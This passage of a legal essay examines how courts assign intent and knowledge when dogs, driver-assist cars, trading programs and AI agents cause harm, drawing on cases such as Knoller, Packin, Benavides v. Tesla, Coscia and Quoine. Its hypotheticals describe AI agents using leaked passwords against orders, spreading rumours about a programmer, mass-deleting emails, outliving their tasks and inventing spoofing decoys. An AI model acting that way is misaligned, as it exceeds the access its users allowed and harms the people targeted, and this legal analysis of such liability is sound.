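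The jury convicted Knoller of second-degree murder on a theory of *implied malice*, which does not require an intention to kill. The charge did not depend on her having set her dog Bane on Whipple, and she testified that she had tried to shield Whipple. The California courts then disagreed about what Knoller had to have known to be guilty of murder. The trial judge thought she had to know that death was highly probable, doubted that she did, and ordered a new trial. The Court of Appeal thought it enough if she knew there was a risk of serious injury. The Supreme Court rejected both tests and held that she had to know she was endangering someone's life and consciously disregard that danger, but did not have to think death likely. It sent the case back for the trial judge to reconsider. The choice of test mattered because the trial judge had no doubt that the couple knew the dogs would hurt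 somebody one day.

The justices traced Whipple's death to Knoller's decision to take Bane through a shared building without a muzzle, knowing that he was dangerous and that she could not control him. In *Nealis*, the act on trial was instead the attack itself, which the owner had ordered. When an owner gives no command, a court has to find an earlier choice by the owner and ask what risk the owner knew about at the time. It no longer matters whether the animal did what the owner wanted. The owner can still be convicted of murder, but for knowingly endangering life rather than for attacking someone.

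### Treating an AI agent as an animal

Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, uses dogs and their relatives to classify AI agents in the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026). Weinstock rates each agent on how dangerous it is and how "domesticated", meaning how closely it is tied to someone who can control it and answer for it. Air Canada's chatbot is a Pomeranian because it did little harm and had an obvious owner. Military AI is a pit bull. An agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code is a fox because it had no owner to control it. A wolf would be an ownerless agent that can empty someone's cryptocurrency wallet. The scheme helps establish whether there is anyone to sue, but it is less useful for determining what that person intended or knew.

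The dog cases help more with that. In Version 2 of the price-list example, the employee let the agent use a stolen password, and it did. That is close to *Fettes*, where the owner loosened the leash, and closer still to *Nealis* if the employee made it clear that the agent should log in. In Version 3, the employee gave no such permission, so the question is what the employee knew about the agent. If the employee had heard that the agent had already used leaked passwords on two jobs for colleagues, the employee's position would be a little like Knoller's. But the main US hacking law requires intentional access, and the Bodoh courts were right that knowing about a danger differs from intending to use it.

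In Version 4, the employee's order not to enter the rival's systems resembles Bodoh's fence. A fence is evidence that the owner did not want the dogs to get out, but also that the owner knew they might. The jury still found against Bodoh because it thought his fence was inadequate for dogs with that history. Whether the employee's order was an adequate precaution depends on how reliably the agent follows such orders and whether the employee had reason to think it might disobey.

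In a paper discussed in a Philosophical Disquisitions post (2019), Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio accept that people become attached to both robots and animals, but argue against the analogy between them. The post supports some of their criticisms but not others. For liability, the comparison is useful but has several limits. The Restatement's animal rules cover only physical harm, so they would not apply to a copied price list. Legislators could change that, and some writers want strict liability for AI anyway, but other differences are harder to remove by legislation.

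Dogs understand a handful of commands, and an owner who shouts "Get her!" leaves little doubt about what the dog should do. A user can give an AI agent pages of goals, background and exceptions. That text often survives, so a court doesn't have to guess what was said, as it might with Fettes's "short phrase". But an instruction such as "get the price list by Friday" describes a result and leaves out the means. The harm may also come long after the instruction, whereas Fettes's dog bit within moments of the phrase. *Acting with AI* (2026) contrasts a request for a draft email, which the user can read before deciding what to do with it, with agents such as OpenClaw, which run on a schedule, remember earlier sessions and send messages on the user's behalf.

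Dogs are also dangerous in fairly predictable ways. Bodoh's own vet testified that a dog that has bitten once is more likely to bite again. Owner liability works adequately for predictable harms, according to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (2025), because an owner should know that a dog can bite and how to prevent it. With AI agents, much depends on how broadly a court describes the tendency. Weinstock mentions agents that have deleted people's emails in bulk. A user who knows only that an agent "deletes emails" has no warning that it will log in with a leaked password, but the break-in is much less surprising if the user knows that the agent "uses whatever access it has, whether or not anyone wanted it to". Section 23 requires the harm to result from the known tendency, but a judge could defend either description.

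An owner learns a dog's temper by living with it, but each user of an AI model sees only a small part of what it does. The developer may receive reports from many users. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) argues that users are hard to hold responsible because they cannot predict how an agent will act, even though they prompted it. Copies of the same model start out identical, however, so one copy's break-in is stronger evidence about the other copies than one Rottweiler's bite is about other Rottweilers.

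This is a reason to judge models by category, as the Restatement does with wild animals. Its drafters also suggested that courts might consider finer categories, such as an unusually dangerous sex of a species. That comment came up in *Rhodes v. MacHugh* (2015), a Washington Court of Appeals case about a ram. But section 23 applies only to tendencies that are *abnormal* for the category. If every agent on the market occasionally used leaked passwords, the behavior would be normal and the section would not apply, which would perversely excuse a dangerous tendency because it had become common.

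A dog's character also changes slowly, whereas a developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight. The new version may have lost the old one's bad habits or acquired new ones. A user who read about break-ins last spring might reasonably believe that the developer has fixed the problem, and a year of good behaviour is less reassuring than it would be in an old dog. The user's knowledge would therefore have to concern a particular version, and probably the tools it could use. The English rule about particular circumstances helps with an agent that behaves perfectly until a login page blocks its way. A user who knows how it reacts to the login page knows about the relevant danger.

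The Restatement's rules apply to an animal's "owner or possessor". For an AI agent, this could mean the user who gave it the task, the deployer who runs it or the developer who can change it. Weinstock worries about strays, which are agents that keep running after their original task has ended, and about chains of agents so long that nobody can connect the last one to a person. Weinstock suggests a digital dog collar that would identify an agent's owner, so that a bank's website could turn away any agent without one. The victim would then have someone to sue, but a court would still need evidence of what that person knew about the version of the agent that was running.

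## Vehicles: from cruise control to no driver

Jene Bodoh could leave his dogs behind a fence and go to Chicago, but traffic law requires whoever is driving to keep control of the car for as long as it moves. There was little doubt about who was driving until machines began to take over parts of the job. Drivers then started to argue that they had handed over the responsibility along with the task.

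### Cruise control and a robot pilot

In *State v. Packin* (1969), a New Jersey speeding case, radar caught Milton Packin going 69 miles per hour in a 50 zone. Packin said that his cruise control had been repaired that morning, that he had set it to 50, and that he hadn't looked at the speedometer again until the car "took off". He argued that the device was driving, and that even if he was the driver, the setting showed he meant to obey the limit.

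The appeal judges rejected both arguments. They held that a motorist who entrusts a car to an automatic device is still driving it, and cannot escape a legal duty "by delegating a task he normally would perform to a mechanical device". Packin's intent was irrelevant because the speeding offence did not require any. He could also have slowed down at any moment by touching the brake.

Police caught Keith Baker driving 77 mph in a 55 mph zone in Kansas. He said that his cruise control had stuck while accelerating, and that he had pressed the off and coast buttons and tapped the brakes, but none of this worked immediately. Baker conceded that speeding was a strict liability offence but argued that his speeding was not a voluntary act. The trial judge refused to hear the evidence, convicted him and fined him $10 plus costs.

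In *State v. Baker* (1977), the Court of Appeals of Kansas agreed that a driver would have a defence if the speeding resulted from something unforeseen that the driver did not cause and could not prevent. Courts in other states had already accepted such defences. Minnesota's highest court had cleared a driver whose brakes failed without warning at a flashing red light, which a later Minnesota opinion, *State v. Miller*, described as beyond the driver's control. A Connecticut court had cleared a speeding driver whose throttle spring broke. The Kansas court distinguished these cases because brakes and throttles are essential parts of a car, whereas Baker had voluntarily delegated part of his control to the cruise control and, by switching it on, became "the agent in causing the act of speeding".

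This distinction has little to do with how much control the driver had when things went wrong. Baker said he fought the device, although the judges noted that he managed to stop when the police told him to. His earlier choice to use a device he could have done without counted against him. That seems fair enough when the penalty is $10, but it would be a harsh basis for a prison sentence. Kansas repealed the speeding statute in 1996, according to the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes, so the case now matters mainly for its reasoning.

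In an earlier autopilot case, the judge looked at what the human did while the machine was in control. On 18 July 1947, a US Army "Black Widow" fighter was flying over Wauseon, Ohio, at 220 miles per hour under what the court called robot control. It hit a small Aeronca Cub, killing the Cub's pilot, Walter Hyde, and his passenger, Joanne Kyle. The army pilot testified that he had looked in all directions every 15 seconds. He had not seen the Cub and did not know he had hit it until he was back at base.

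In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), Judge Freed did not believe the pilot had kept a proper lookout, and held that the duty to keep one is "unavoidable" for those in charge of a plane under robot control. Freed did not need to decide whether the autopilot's flying was the pilot's own act, because the pilot was negligent in failing to watch. The families recovered a little under $20,000 from the government.

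### Drivers who were supposed to be watching

Most disputes about partly automated cars also concern a failure to watch. SAE International, an engineering society, publishes a scale of driving automation that many regulators use. Packin's cruise control would be at Level 0, since it could not react to traffic. A Level 1 car controls either its steering or its speed, and a Level 2 car controls both, but at both levels the driver has to supervise throughout. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car needs no human within the conditions it was designed for, such as a particular city in good weather, and a Level 5 car has no such limits.

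On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a dark street in Tempe, Arizona, with her bicycle. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never classified her correctly or predicted that she would move into the car's path. Uber had deactivated automatic emergency braking and relied on the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to intervene. The authorities say Vasquez was looking down at a phone that was streaming the television show *The Voice*. Her lawyers said she was looking at Uber's staff messaging program and the show was playing on another phone.

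Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, but in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of death or injury, so the conviction did not depend on her having caused Herzberg's death. The prosecutor told the judge, "The defendant had one job and one job only." Her lawyer answered that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. Prosecutors had already declined to charge the company. Federal crash investigators found that Vasquez's inattention was the main cause, but listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor oversight of its drivers as contributing factors.

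*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a comment on the case, classifies the car as Level 3 and asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. People are bad at monitoring a machine that almost never requires them to intervene. But Uber was paying Vasquez to watch the road, which makes her case easier than that of a car owner who has bought a system called Autopilot.

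Kevin Aziz Riad, a limousine driver, was using Autopilot on 29 December 2019 when his Tesla left a freeway near Los Angeles, ran a red light at 74 miles per hour and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported that he appeared to be the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash involving a partly automated car. He pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter, which Fortune's *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000* (2023) describes as manslaughter with gross negligence. He had faced more than seven years in prison, but in June 2023 a judge sentenced him to probation, for two years according to Autobody News' *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation*. The restitution order that December was for just over $23,000.

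Neither case went to trial, so neither produced a ruling on how closely a human must supervise a car. Both prosecutions concerned inattention, and nobody suggested that Aziz Riad wanted his car to run the light.

### Dividing the blame with the manufacturer

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury had to decide how much of the blame for a fatal crash belonged to the manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. His Tesla went through a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

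Autopilot is a Level 2 system, and its instructions warned drivers not to use it on roads with stop signs or crossing traffic, but the car still let McGee turn it on there. Drivers who ignored warnings to pay attention got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot until they shifted into park and then back into drive. McGee had collected 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the day of the crash, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. An expert for the victims testified that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla dismissed that claim as speculation.

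On 1 August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, as The Express Tribune (2025) reported, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had settled with the victims earlier and was not a defendant. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that the victims in most fatal Autopilot crashes have been the drivers themselves. In most states, a driver found 67% at fault would recover nothing.

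Tesla asked the judge in August 2025 to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee was the sole cause. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and Tesla said that no car on sale in 2019 could have avoided the crash. This is a good answer to the claim that the car should have braked, but it is less convincing on the strikeouts, because Tesla's design depended on an attentive driver and the car had repeatedly registered that McGee was not attentive.

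Judge Beth Bloom refused the request in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argued in a supporting brief that the verdict punishes a manufacturer for adding one safety feature without adding several more. The Washington Legal Foundation, in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), objected to the punitive award because the jury had mainly blamed the driver. The Chamber still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March, but its sponsor can reintroduce it, Electrek reports. Tesla settled another lawsuit over an Autopilot death in September, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially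 Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026).

The New Jersey and Kansas judges only had to decide whether the person in the seat was driving. The *Benavides* jury assumed McGee was driving and still assigned a third of the responsibility to the company that designed the car. Treating the car as McGee's instrument therefore did not protect its manufacturer.

### Owners who lend a car

McGee owned the Tesla he was driving. If he had lent it to a friend who then crashed, Florida law could have made McGee pay as well. Under the state's *dangerous instrumentality* rule, an owner who voluntarily entrusts a car to someone is liable for that person's negligent driving. This holds even if the owner wasn't in the car, intended no harm, and chose the driver carefully. The Florida Supreme Court applied the rule to cars in 1920, in *Southern Cotton Oil Co. v. Anderson*.

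Forbidding the use that led to the crash is no defence either. In *Susco Car Rental System v. Leonard* (1959), a rental company was liable for an accident caused by someone other than its customer, even though the rental contract barred anyone else from driving without the company's consent. The court held that an owner escapes liability only if the use amounts to something like theft. Legislators have since softened the rule. Florida caps the liability of a private owner who lends a car, generally at $100,000 per injured person and $300,000 per accident, and since 2005 a federal statute has protected rental companies that were not themselves at fault.

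Despite its name, this is a rule of attribution. The court treats the driver's negligence as the owner's so that the victim can recover from someone able to pay. A judgment against the owner is therefore not evidence of what the owner intended.

### Cars without a driver

It makes little sense to punish a car's occupant for not watching the road once nobody has to watch it. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* and laws in several US states therefore no longer treat the occupant as the driver.

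| Law | When it applies | Who takes the driver's place |
|---|---|---|
| UK, person at the controls | An authorised feature is engaged, and the person could take control but hasn't | The company registered as responsible for how the vehicle drives |
| UK, nobody in charge | An authorised vehicle travels empty or with passengers only | The same company, and a licensed operator that oversees the vehicle |
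| Florida | An automated driving system is engaged | The system itself, as "operator" |
| Texas | An automated driving system is engaged | The system's owner, but only for traffic and vehicle laws |
| California | A car with no human operator breaks a traffic rule | The manufacturer, which receives a notice from the police |

Under the British scheme, a vehicle must first pass a self-driving test. Section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires it to have a feature that can drive it "safely and legally", which officials assess for the places and circumstances in which it will travel. The authorisation must specify those places and circumstances, and how the user switches the feature on and off, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The same car could therefore be self-driving on a motorway but not in a village.

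The Act uses the term *user-in-charge* for a person who sits at the controls while such a feature drives. This person commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives. The immunity can also cover an offence that happens just after the user takes over, if the user drove as carefully as a competent driver would have. It ends if the car issues a demand to take over and the user doesn't do so within the time allowed. It also doesn't cover "the condition or qualifications of the driver", so it doesn't protect a user who is drunk or has no licence.

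The registered company, which SHMA calls the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If the car runs a red light, regulators can penalise the company or withdraw its authorisation, but nobody is guilty of careless driving. The Act does make it a crime to give false safety information or to withhold safety information, and these offences concern what people at the company knew and said. Victims claim from the vehicle's insurer under a 2018 statute, according to Shoosmiths.

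Much of this is not yet in force. The Department for Transport said in June 2025 that the full Act would take effect from the second half of 2027, with small pilots from spring 2026. Rules on permits for automated passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* reports that restrictions on how companies may market automated vehicles begin on 7 January 2027.

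Florida's choice of the software as operator is the oddest in America, since no court can fine software. In practice, it establishes that the passengers are not the operators. Texas avoids the problem by naming the system's owner. California's original statute on autonomous vehicles names the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever caused the technology to engage. That did little to help police in San Bruno who stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn in September 2025 and had nobody to ticket. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The notice is not itself a fine, but the manufacturer must report it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which decides who may run driverless cars.

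### What an open-ended agent lacks

Mukherjee and Chang argue that modern AI is neither of the two kinds of actor tort law is built for: a tool with little autonomy that a legal person controls, or an autonomous person who can be liable directly. The vehicle cases suggest that this matters less in a civil claim than they think. The *Benavides* jury divided responsibility for a partly autonomous machine between a driver and a manufacturer without needing a new legal category. British legislators did create new categories, but only for the humans and companies around the car.

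Those inventions are hard to copy for AI agents, because driving is an unusually well-defined task. A car has to get from one place to another without hitting anything or breaking traffic rules that everyone knows in advance. Officials can compare its driving with that of a careful human and list the roads on which it is safe. An agent with a web browser that is told to "get me the price list by Friday" might read a catalogue, write to a supplier or try a leaked password, and nobody has certified it for any of these. A deployer could limit what an agent can do by confining it to a few websites and tools, much as the plaintiffs in *Benavides* argued Tesla should have confined Autopilot to suitable roads. An agent that only files expense claims in one company's system might be easy to license, but it would no longer be open-ended.

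Drivers also need a licence, and the British immunity applies only if a company has registered to take responsibility. Nobody has to register before releasing an AI agent. If legislators gave users of AI agents the same immunity without making a company responsible instead, the victim of a break-in might have nobody to claim against.

The SAE levels specify when a driver may look away. Researchers have proposed similar scales for AI agents, but users have no official standard for how closely to watch. Packin could touch the brake, and the army pilot could look out of the window. The employee who wants the price list could in principle approve every step the agent takes, but then the agent would save little work, and a person who approves hundreds of steps a day will soon stop reading them. A court could reasonably expect the employee to check before the agent deletes files or logs in somewhere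 new. It would be much less reasonable to demand the constant lookout of *Brouse* from someone who used the agent to avoid having to watch. The deployer is in a better position to make the agent stop and ask, and if its records show that a user approves everything within a second, it has the same sort of warning Tesla had about McGee.

The cruise-control cases apply most easily to AI agents where a rule requires no fault. If the employee has a strict duty to keep customers' data safe, *Packin* is a good reason to reject the excuse that an agent was handling the data. The main US hacking law is different because it requires intentional access. In Version 4 of the price-list example, the employee ordered the agent to stay out of the rival's systems, just as Packin set his dial to 50. The setting did not help Packin, but the order could be the employee's best evidence in a hacking trial.

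A legislature could also adapt Florida's rule for owners, so that the firm pays for a break-in even though its employee forbade it, as the rental company had to pay in *Susco*. But the Florida rule depends on a negligent driver, so a court would have to decide what counts as negligence when software takes the driver's place. In the price-list example, the court could ask what a careful human researcher would have done, and that researcher would not have used a leaked password. This comparison is less useful when an agent does something no person does, such as testing thousands of login pages in an hour.

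## Trading programs and automated contracts: reading intent from fixed instructions

Trading programs already do things no person does, such as placing an order and withdrawing it a few thousandths of a second later. Nobody sees such an order before it reaches the market. A court that needs to know what the trader intended therefore has to look at when somebody designed the program, or when somebody found out what it was doing and left it running. This approach works well if a person wrote down in advance what the program would do.

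### Michael Coscia's decoy orders

In 2010 the US Congress made *spoofing* a crime. The statute defines it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". A spoofer places large orders that look like real supply or demand, waits for other traders to adjust their prices, and withdraws the orders before anyone accepts them. Traders may lawfully cancel orders, so the crime depends on what the trader intended when placing them.

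The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Coscia* (2017) concerned a trader who, for about ten weeks in 2011, used software to move prices with large orders that it then cancelled. In one round of copper trading, Michael Coscia offered to sell five contracts at 32755, above the market price. His software then placed large orders to buy at 32740, 32745 and 32750. These created an impression of rising demand, and his five contracts sold at 32755. The software then offered to buy five contracts at 32750 and placed large orders to sell, for 184 contracts in all, at 32770 and 32765. The price fell, Coscia bought his five contracts, and the software cancelled the large orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second. Over the ten weeks, he placed more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4 million.

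Coscia had commissioned two programs for this, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, from a designer named Jeremiah Park. Park testified that Coscia wanted them to act "[l]ike a decoy" and to "pump" the market. The programs cancelled the large orders in any of three circumstances:

- a set time had passed, usually a matter of milliseconds;
- another trader had accepted part of a large order;
- the small order on the other side had traded in full.

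An honest trader might well use a timer, but the rule about partial trades is harder to explain, because someone who wants fifty contracts is normally pleased to get the first ten. The small orders had no such rule. When investigators asked Coscia why, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed."

The trading records matched the design. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of Coscia's small orders traded, but only 0.08% of his large ones. On the Intercontinental Exchange the figures were about 52% and 0.5%. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders.

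Coscia pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. He also argued that his orders were real, since anyone could accept them while they were open, and thousands of trades had resulted. The judges replied that a lawful conditional order, such as an instruction to sell if the price falls to a certain level, is meant to trade when the condition occurs. Coscia never meant his large orders to trade. The judges wrote that the cancellation rules, read together, "clearly indicate an intent to cancel". They upheld his conviction and his three-year prison sentence.

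The prosecution had to prove that Coscia intended to cancel the orders when he placed them. He can't have thought separately about each of 450,000 orders, but he didn't need to, because every order followed a plan he had already approved. The Brineys' shotgun also carried out a plan made in advance, but a court had to infer that plan from how the gun was aimed and loaded, whereas Coscia's was written out as rules. The judges also relied on Park's testimony and the trading records, and noted that no single piece of circumstantial evidence necessarily proves spoofing.

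### The case against Jitesh Thakkar

Park built the decoy programs, but the trial was about Coscia's intent. In 2018 prosecutors instead charged a programmer, Jitesh Thakkar, with one count of conspiracy and two of spoofing, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Jitesh Thakkar*. Thakkar's company had written custom software for Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom many blamed for the 2010 "flash crash" in American share prices. Sarao, who had pleaded guilty, testified for the government.

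Partway through the trial, the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy because there was no evidence of any agreement between the two men, according to Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019). The spoofing counts went to the jury on the theory that Thakkar had aided Sarao, and Perkins Coie's *Novel Spoofing Case Against Software Developer Ends in Mistrial* describes Thakkar's knowledge as central to that case. The jury split ten to two in favour of acquittal, and the judge declared a mistrial on 9 April 2019. The government decided not to retry Thakkar, and the judge dismissed the case. Wired's *When Coding Is Criminal* (2019) reported that Thakkar's lawyer had compared the prosecution to trying a salesperson for selling a phone that someone later used in a drug crime.

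A hung jury gives no reasons and sets no precedent, but the contrast with Coscia is still useful. Code can show what a program does and is good evidence of what the customer who ordered it wanted, but it is weaker evidence of what the programmer knew about the customer's plans. Park could tell the jury what Coscia, the defendant, had asked for, whereas Thakkar's prosecutors had to prove that a supplier understood and assisted someone else's purpose. The developer of a general AI agent is even further removed from the user's purpose than Thakkar, who built his software for one particular customer.

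### Ether at 250 times the market price

Coscia's programs did what he wanted. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a program made its owner a large profit in a way nobody had expected, and the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what the owner knew.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed about 98% of its market-making orders, which are standing offers to buy and sell that let other customers trade at any time. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed these orders. The program could no longer collect prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders for trades between ether and bitcoin. The existing orders ran down over the next six days.

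Two customers had borrowed ether from Quoine. With so few orders left, Quoine's system calculated that they might be unable to repay, and it automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software normally calculated its prices from the other orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, a B2C2 director who had written almost all of the software, had given it a fallback price for when there were too few orders to work from. The fallback was 10 bitcoin for one ether, while the market rate was about 0.04.

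On 19 April, B2C2 sold about 309 ether in 13 trades for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the market rate the ether was worth roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine noticed the next day and cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine's main defence was *unilateral mistake*. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knows of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside under equity, a more flexible body of judge-made rules, if the other side ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Both rules depend on what B2C2 knew, but nobody at B2C2 was aware of the trades until the next morning.

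Quoine suggested imagining that the traders had met on the floor of an exchange on 19 April. Nobody there would have knowingly paid 10 bitcoin for one ether. Four of the five judges rejected this as "wholly artificial", because the parties had chosen to let programs trade for them without a last look. Their own approach, in paragraphs 97 to 104 of the judgment, has several steps:

1. A deterministic program can generally do only what its programmer has programmed it to do.
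2. The parties themselves knew nothing about the individual trades, so a court has to work backwards from the program's output to the programmer's state of mind.
3. The relevant period runs from the programming until the contract is formed. If someone learns of a mistake during that time and leaves the program running to profit from it, that knowledge counts too.
4. The programmer need not have foreseen the details of the mistake. It is enough to have had that type of mistake in mind.

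The last step answers the legal scholars Low and Mik, who had objected that the trial judge's similar approach required a programmer to predict the future like Nostradamus.

The judges then framed the test as whether the programmer, when writing the program, knew or should have known that the offer "would only ever be accepted" by someone who was mistaken, and whether the programmer meant to profit from that. A paragraph later they put the first part more loosely, asking whether the programmer contemplated, or ought to have contemplated, that a mistake might arise. The difference could matter because most programmers who set an extreme fallback price could imagine somebody accepting it by mistake, but few would think that only a mistaken person could accept it.

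The judges applied the stricter wording to Boonen. He knew that the fallback would apply if the exchange ran out of orders, but he thought such a trade unlikely and had not considered in any detail how it might happen. He wanted to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something extraordinary occurred. He had also lowered the price twice, from "a very high number" to 50 bitcoin and then to 10, which does not suggest he was setting a trap. The trial judge had called the programming opportunistic but not sinister. The majority agreed, and also held that the borrowers had been mistaken about how Quoine's exchange would operate, not about a term of the contract. Quoine therefore lost on breach of contract.

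Boonen was both the programmer and a director of the firm, so the court did not have to decide what happens when a firm buys its software from a stranger. The strict test makes little sense in that case, because the stranger's thoughts about fallback prices would be weak evidence of whether the buyer was honest, and the buyer might never have looked at the code.

### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former British judge who sat on the court as an international judge, would have let Quoine undo the trades. Lord Mance described computers as "outworkers, not overlords". He thought the contract should be voidable in equity if any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would at once have seen that some fundamental error had occurred. He thought a trader obviously would have, because Boonen had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

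The majority thought the email irrelevant, since Boonen wrote it after the trades. If anything, they said, it showed that he had not planned to exploit a breakdown, because someone who had would hardly have reported it. That is a good answer to an accusation of dishonesty but a less persuasive reason to let B2C2 keep the money. Lord Mance thought it unconscionable to keep a windfall after recognising it as one, and he was not accusing Boonen of planning anything.

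His test is useful for less predictable software because a court can apply it without knowing why the program acted as it did. But it is a test for undoing a contract, and it establishes what someone *would* have known. A criminal court could not convict Coscia of intending to cancel orders merely because he would have approved of the cancellations if he had seen them.

### Contracts that nobody reviewed

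The judges in *Quoine* also had to explain how the parties could have agreed to trades they knew nothing about. They drew on *Software Solutions Partners* (2007), an English insurance case. Brokers typed a customer's details into a program, which calculated quotes using criteria the insurers had set and issued a policy when the customer accepted. The English High Court held that an insurer had to honour such a policy even if it did not yet know the policy existed, because the insurer had invited brokers to make contracts through the software. The court compared this to a car-park ticket machine, whose owner makes an offer by presenting the machine as ready to take money.

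American legislators reached the same result by statute. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, lets the parties' "electronic agents" form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. The official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it, but add that courts may read the definition differently if such programs come to act autonomously.

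In July 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, or UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can enact if they wish. It covers deterministic and non-deterministic systems alike. UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a guide, in which automated systems are "tools with no independent will or legal personality". Three of its rules matter here:

- **Article 5.** A contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed what the system did.
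- **Article 7.** Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, a system's action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected.
- **Article 8.** This article is optional. The other party cannot rely on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

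Suppose a firm tells an AI agent to buy ten office chairs and the agent orders a thousand. Article 7 attributes the order to the firm, but under Article 8 the seller may be unable to enforce it if the firm could not reasonably have expected the order and a small office's request for a thousand chairs should have made the seller suspicious. If the seller is a warehouse that regularly ships that many chairs, the firm may have to pay for them.

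Article 8 might have helped Quoine's customers, who could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price. But it does not specify when the other party must have known this, and much of the disagreement between the judges in *Quoine* was about that timing. B2C2 probably loses if knowledge the next morning counts, but it has the same defence as before if only knowledge before the trade counts.

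The drafters considered adding a rule on state of mind, and one suggestion was that a court could infer it from the design of the system and the circumstances in which the person put it into operation. They left the rule out because legal requirements vary so much, and the guide leaves judges to identify the relevant factors. The Model Law therefore attributes a trade to a person but doesn't determine what that person meant or knew.

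*EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the European Commission was weighing whether to use the Model Law or non-binding measures such as voluntary contract terms. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) sets out draft terms for the European Law Institute, which had not adopted them as of May.

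### Replacing the rules with a goal

Both *Coscia* and *Quoine* depended on a person having chosen what the program would do. The table shows what happens to each test as people choose less of what the program does.

| What the trader provides | *Coscia*: intent to cancel | *Quoine*: knowledge of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The cancellation rules show it | The court asks why the programmer chose the price |
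| A learning program with a revealing reward | The reward may show it | The reward may show it |
| A learning program or AI agent told only to make a profit | The instructions show nothing either way | The programmer never chose the offer |
| The same program, after the trader finds out what it does and leaves it on | The decision to continue may show it | The later knowledge counts |

Suppose Coscia had asked Park for a program that learned by trial and error in a simulated market. It would try different orders, receive a score after each round, and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to score higher. If placing large orders and quickly withdrawing them raised its score, it would do so more often. The prosecution could not show the jury a cancellation rule, because the program would contain only weights.

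Somebody would still have chosen the score, though. If Coscia had asked Park to add points whenever the price moved towards his small order and subtract points whenever a large order traded, that formula would be nearly as damning as the original rules, because it also describes a decoy. A learned strategy is therefore not enough to defeat the test in *Coscia*.

The test fails when the score is simply profit. Honest traders want profit too, so the instruction does not favour spoofing over any lawful strategy. Trading records identical to Coscia's, down to the 0.08%, would still show that the large orders worked as decoys, but not that the decoys were the trader's idea. The same is true if a trader tells an AI agent to "make money in copper" and the agent devises the decoys itself. The text the agent wrote while planning might explain its strategy, but whether such text is reliable is a separate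 problem.

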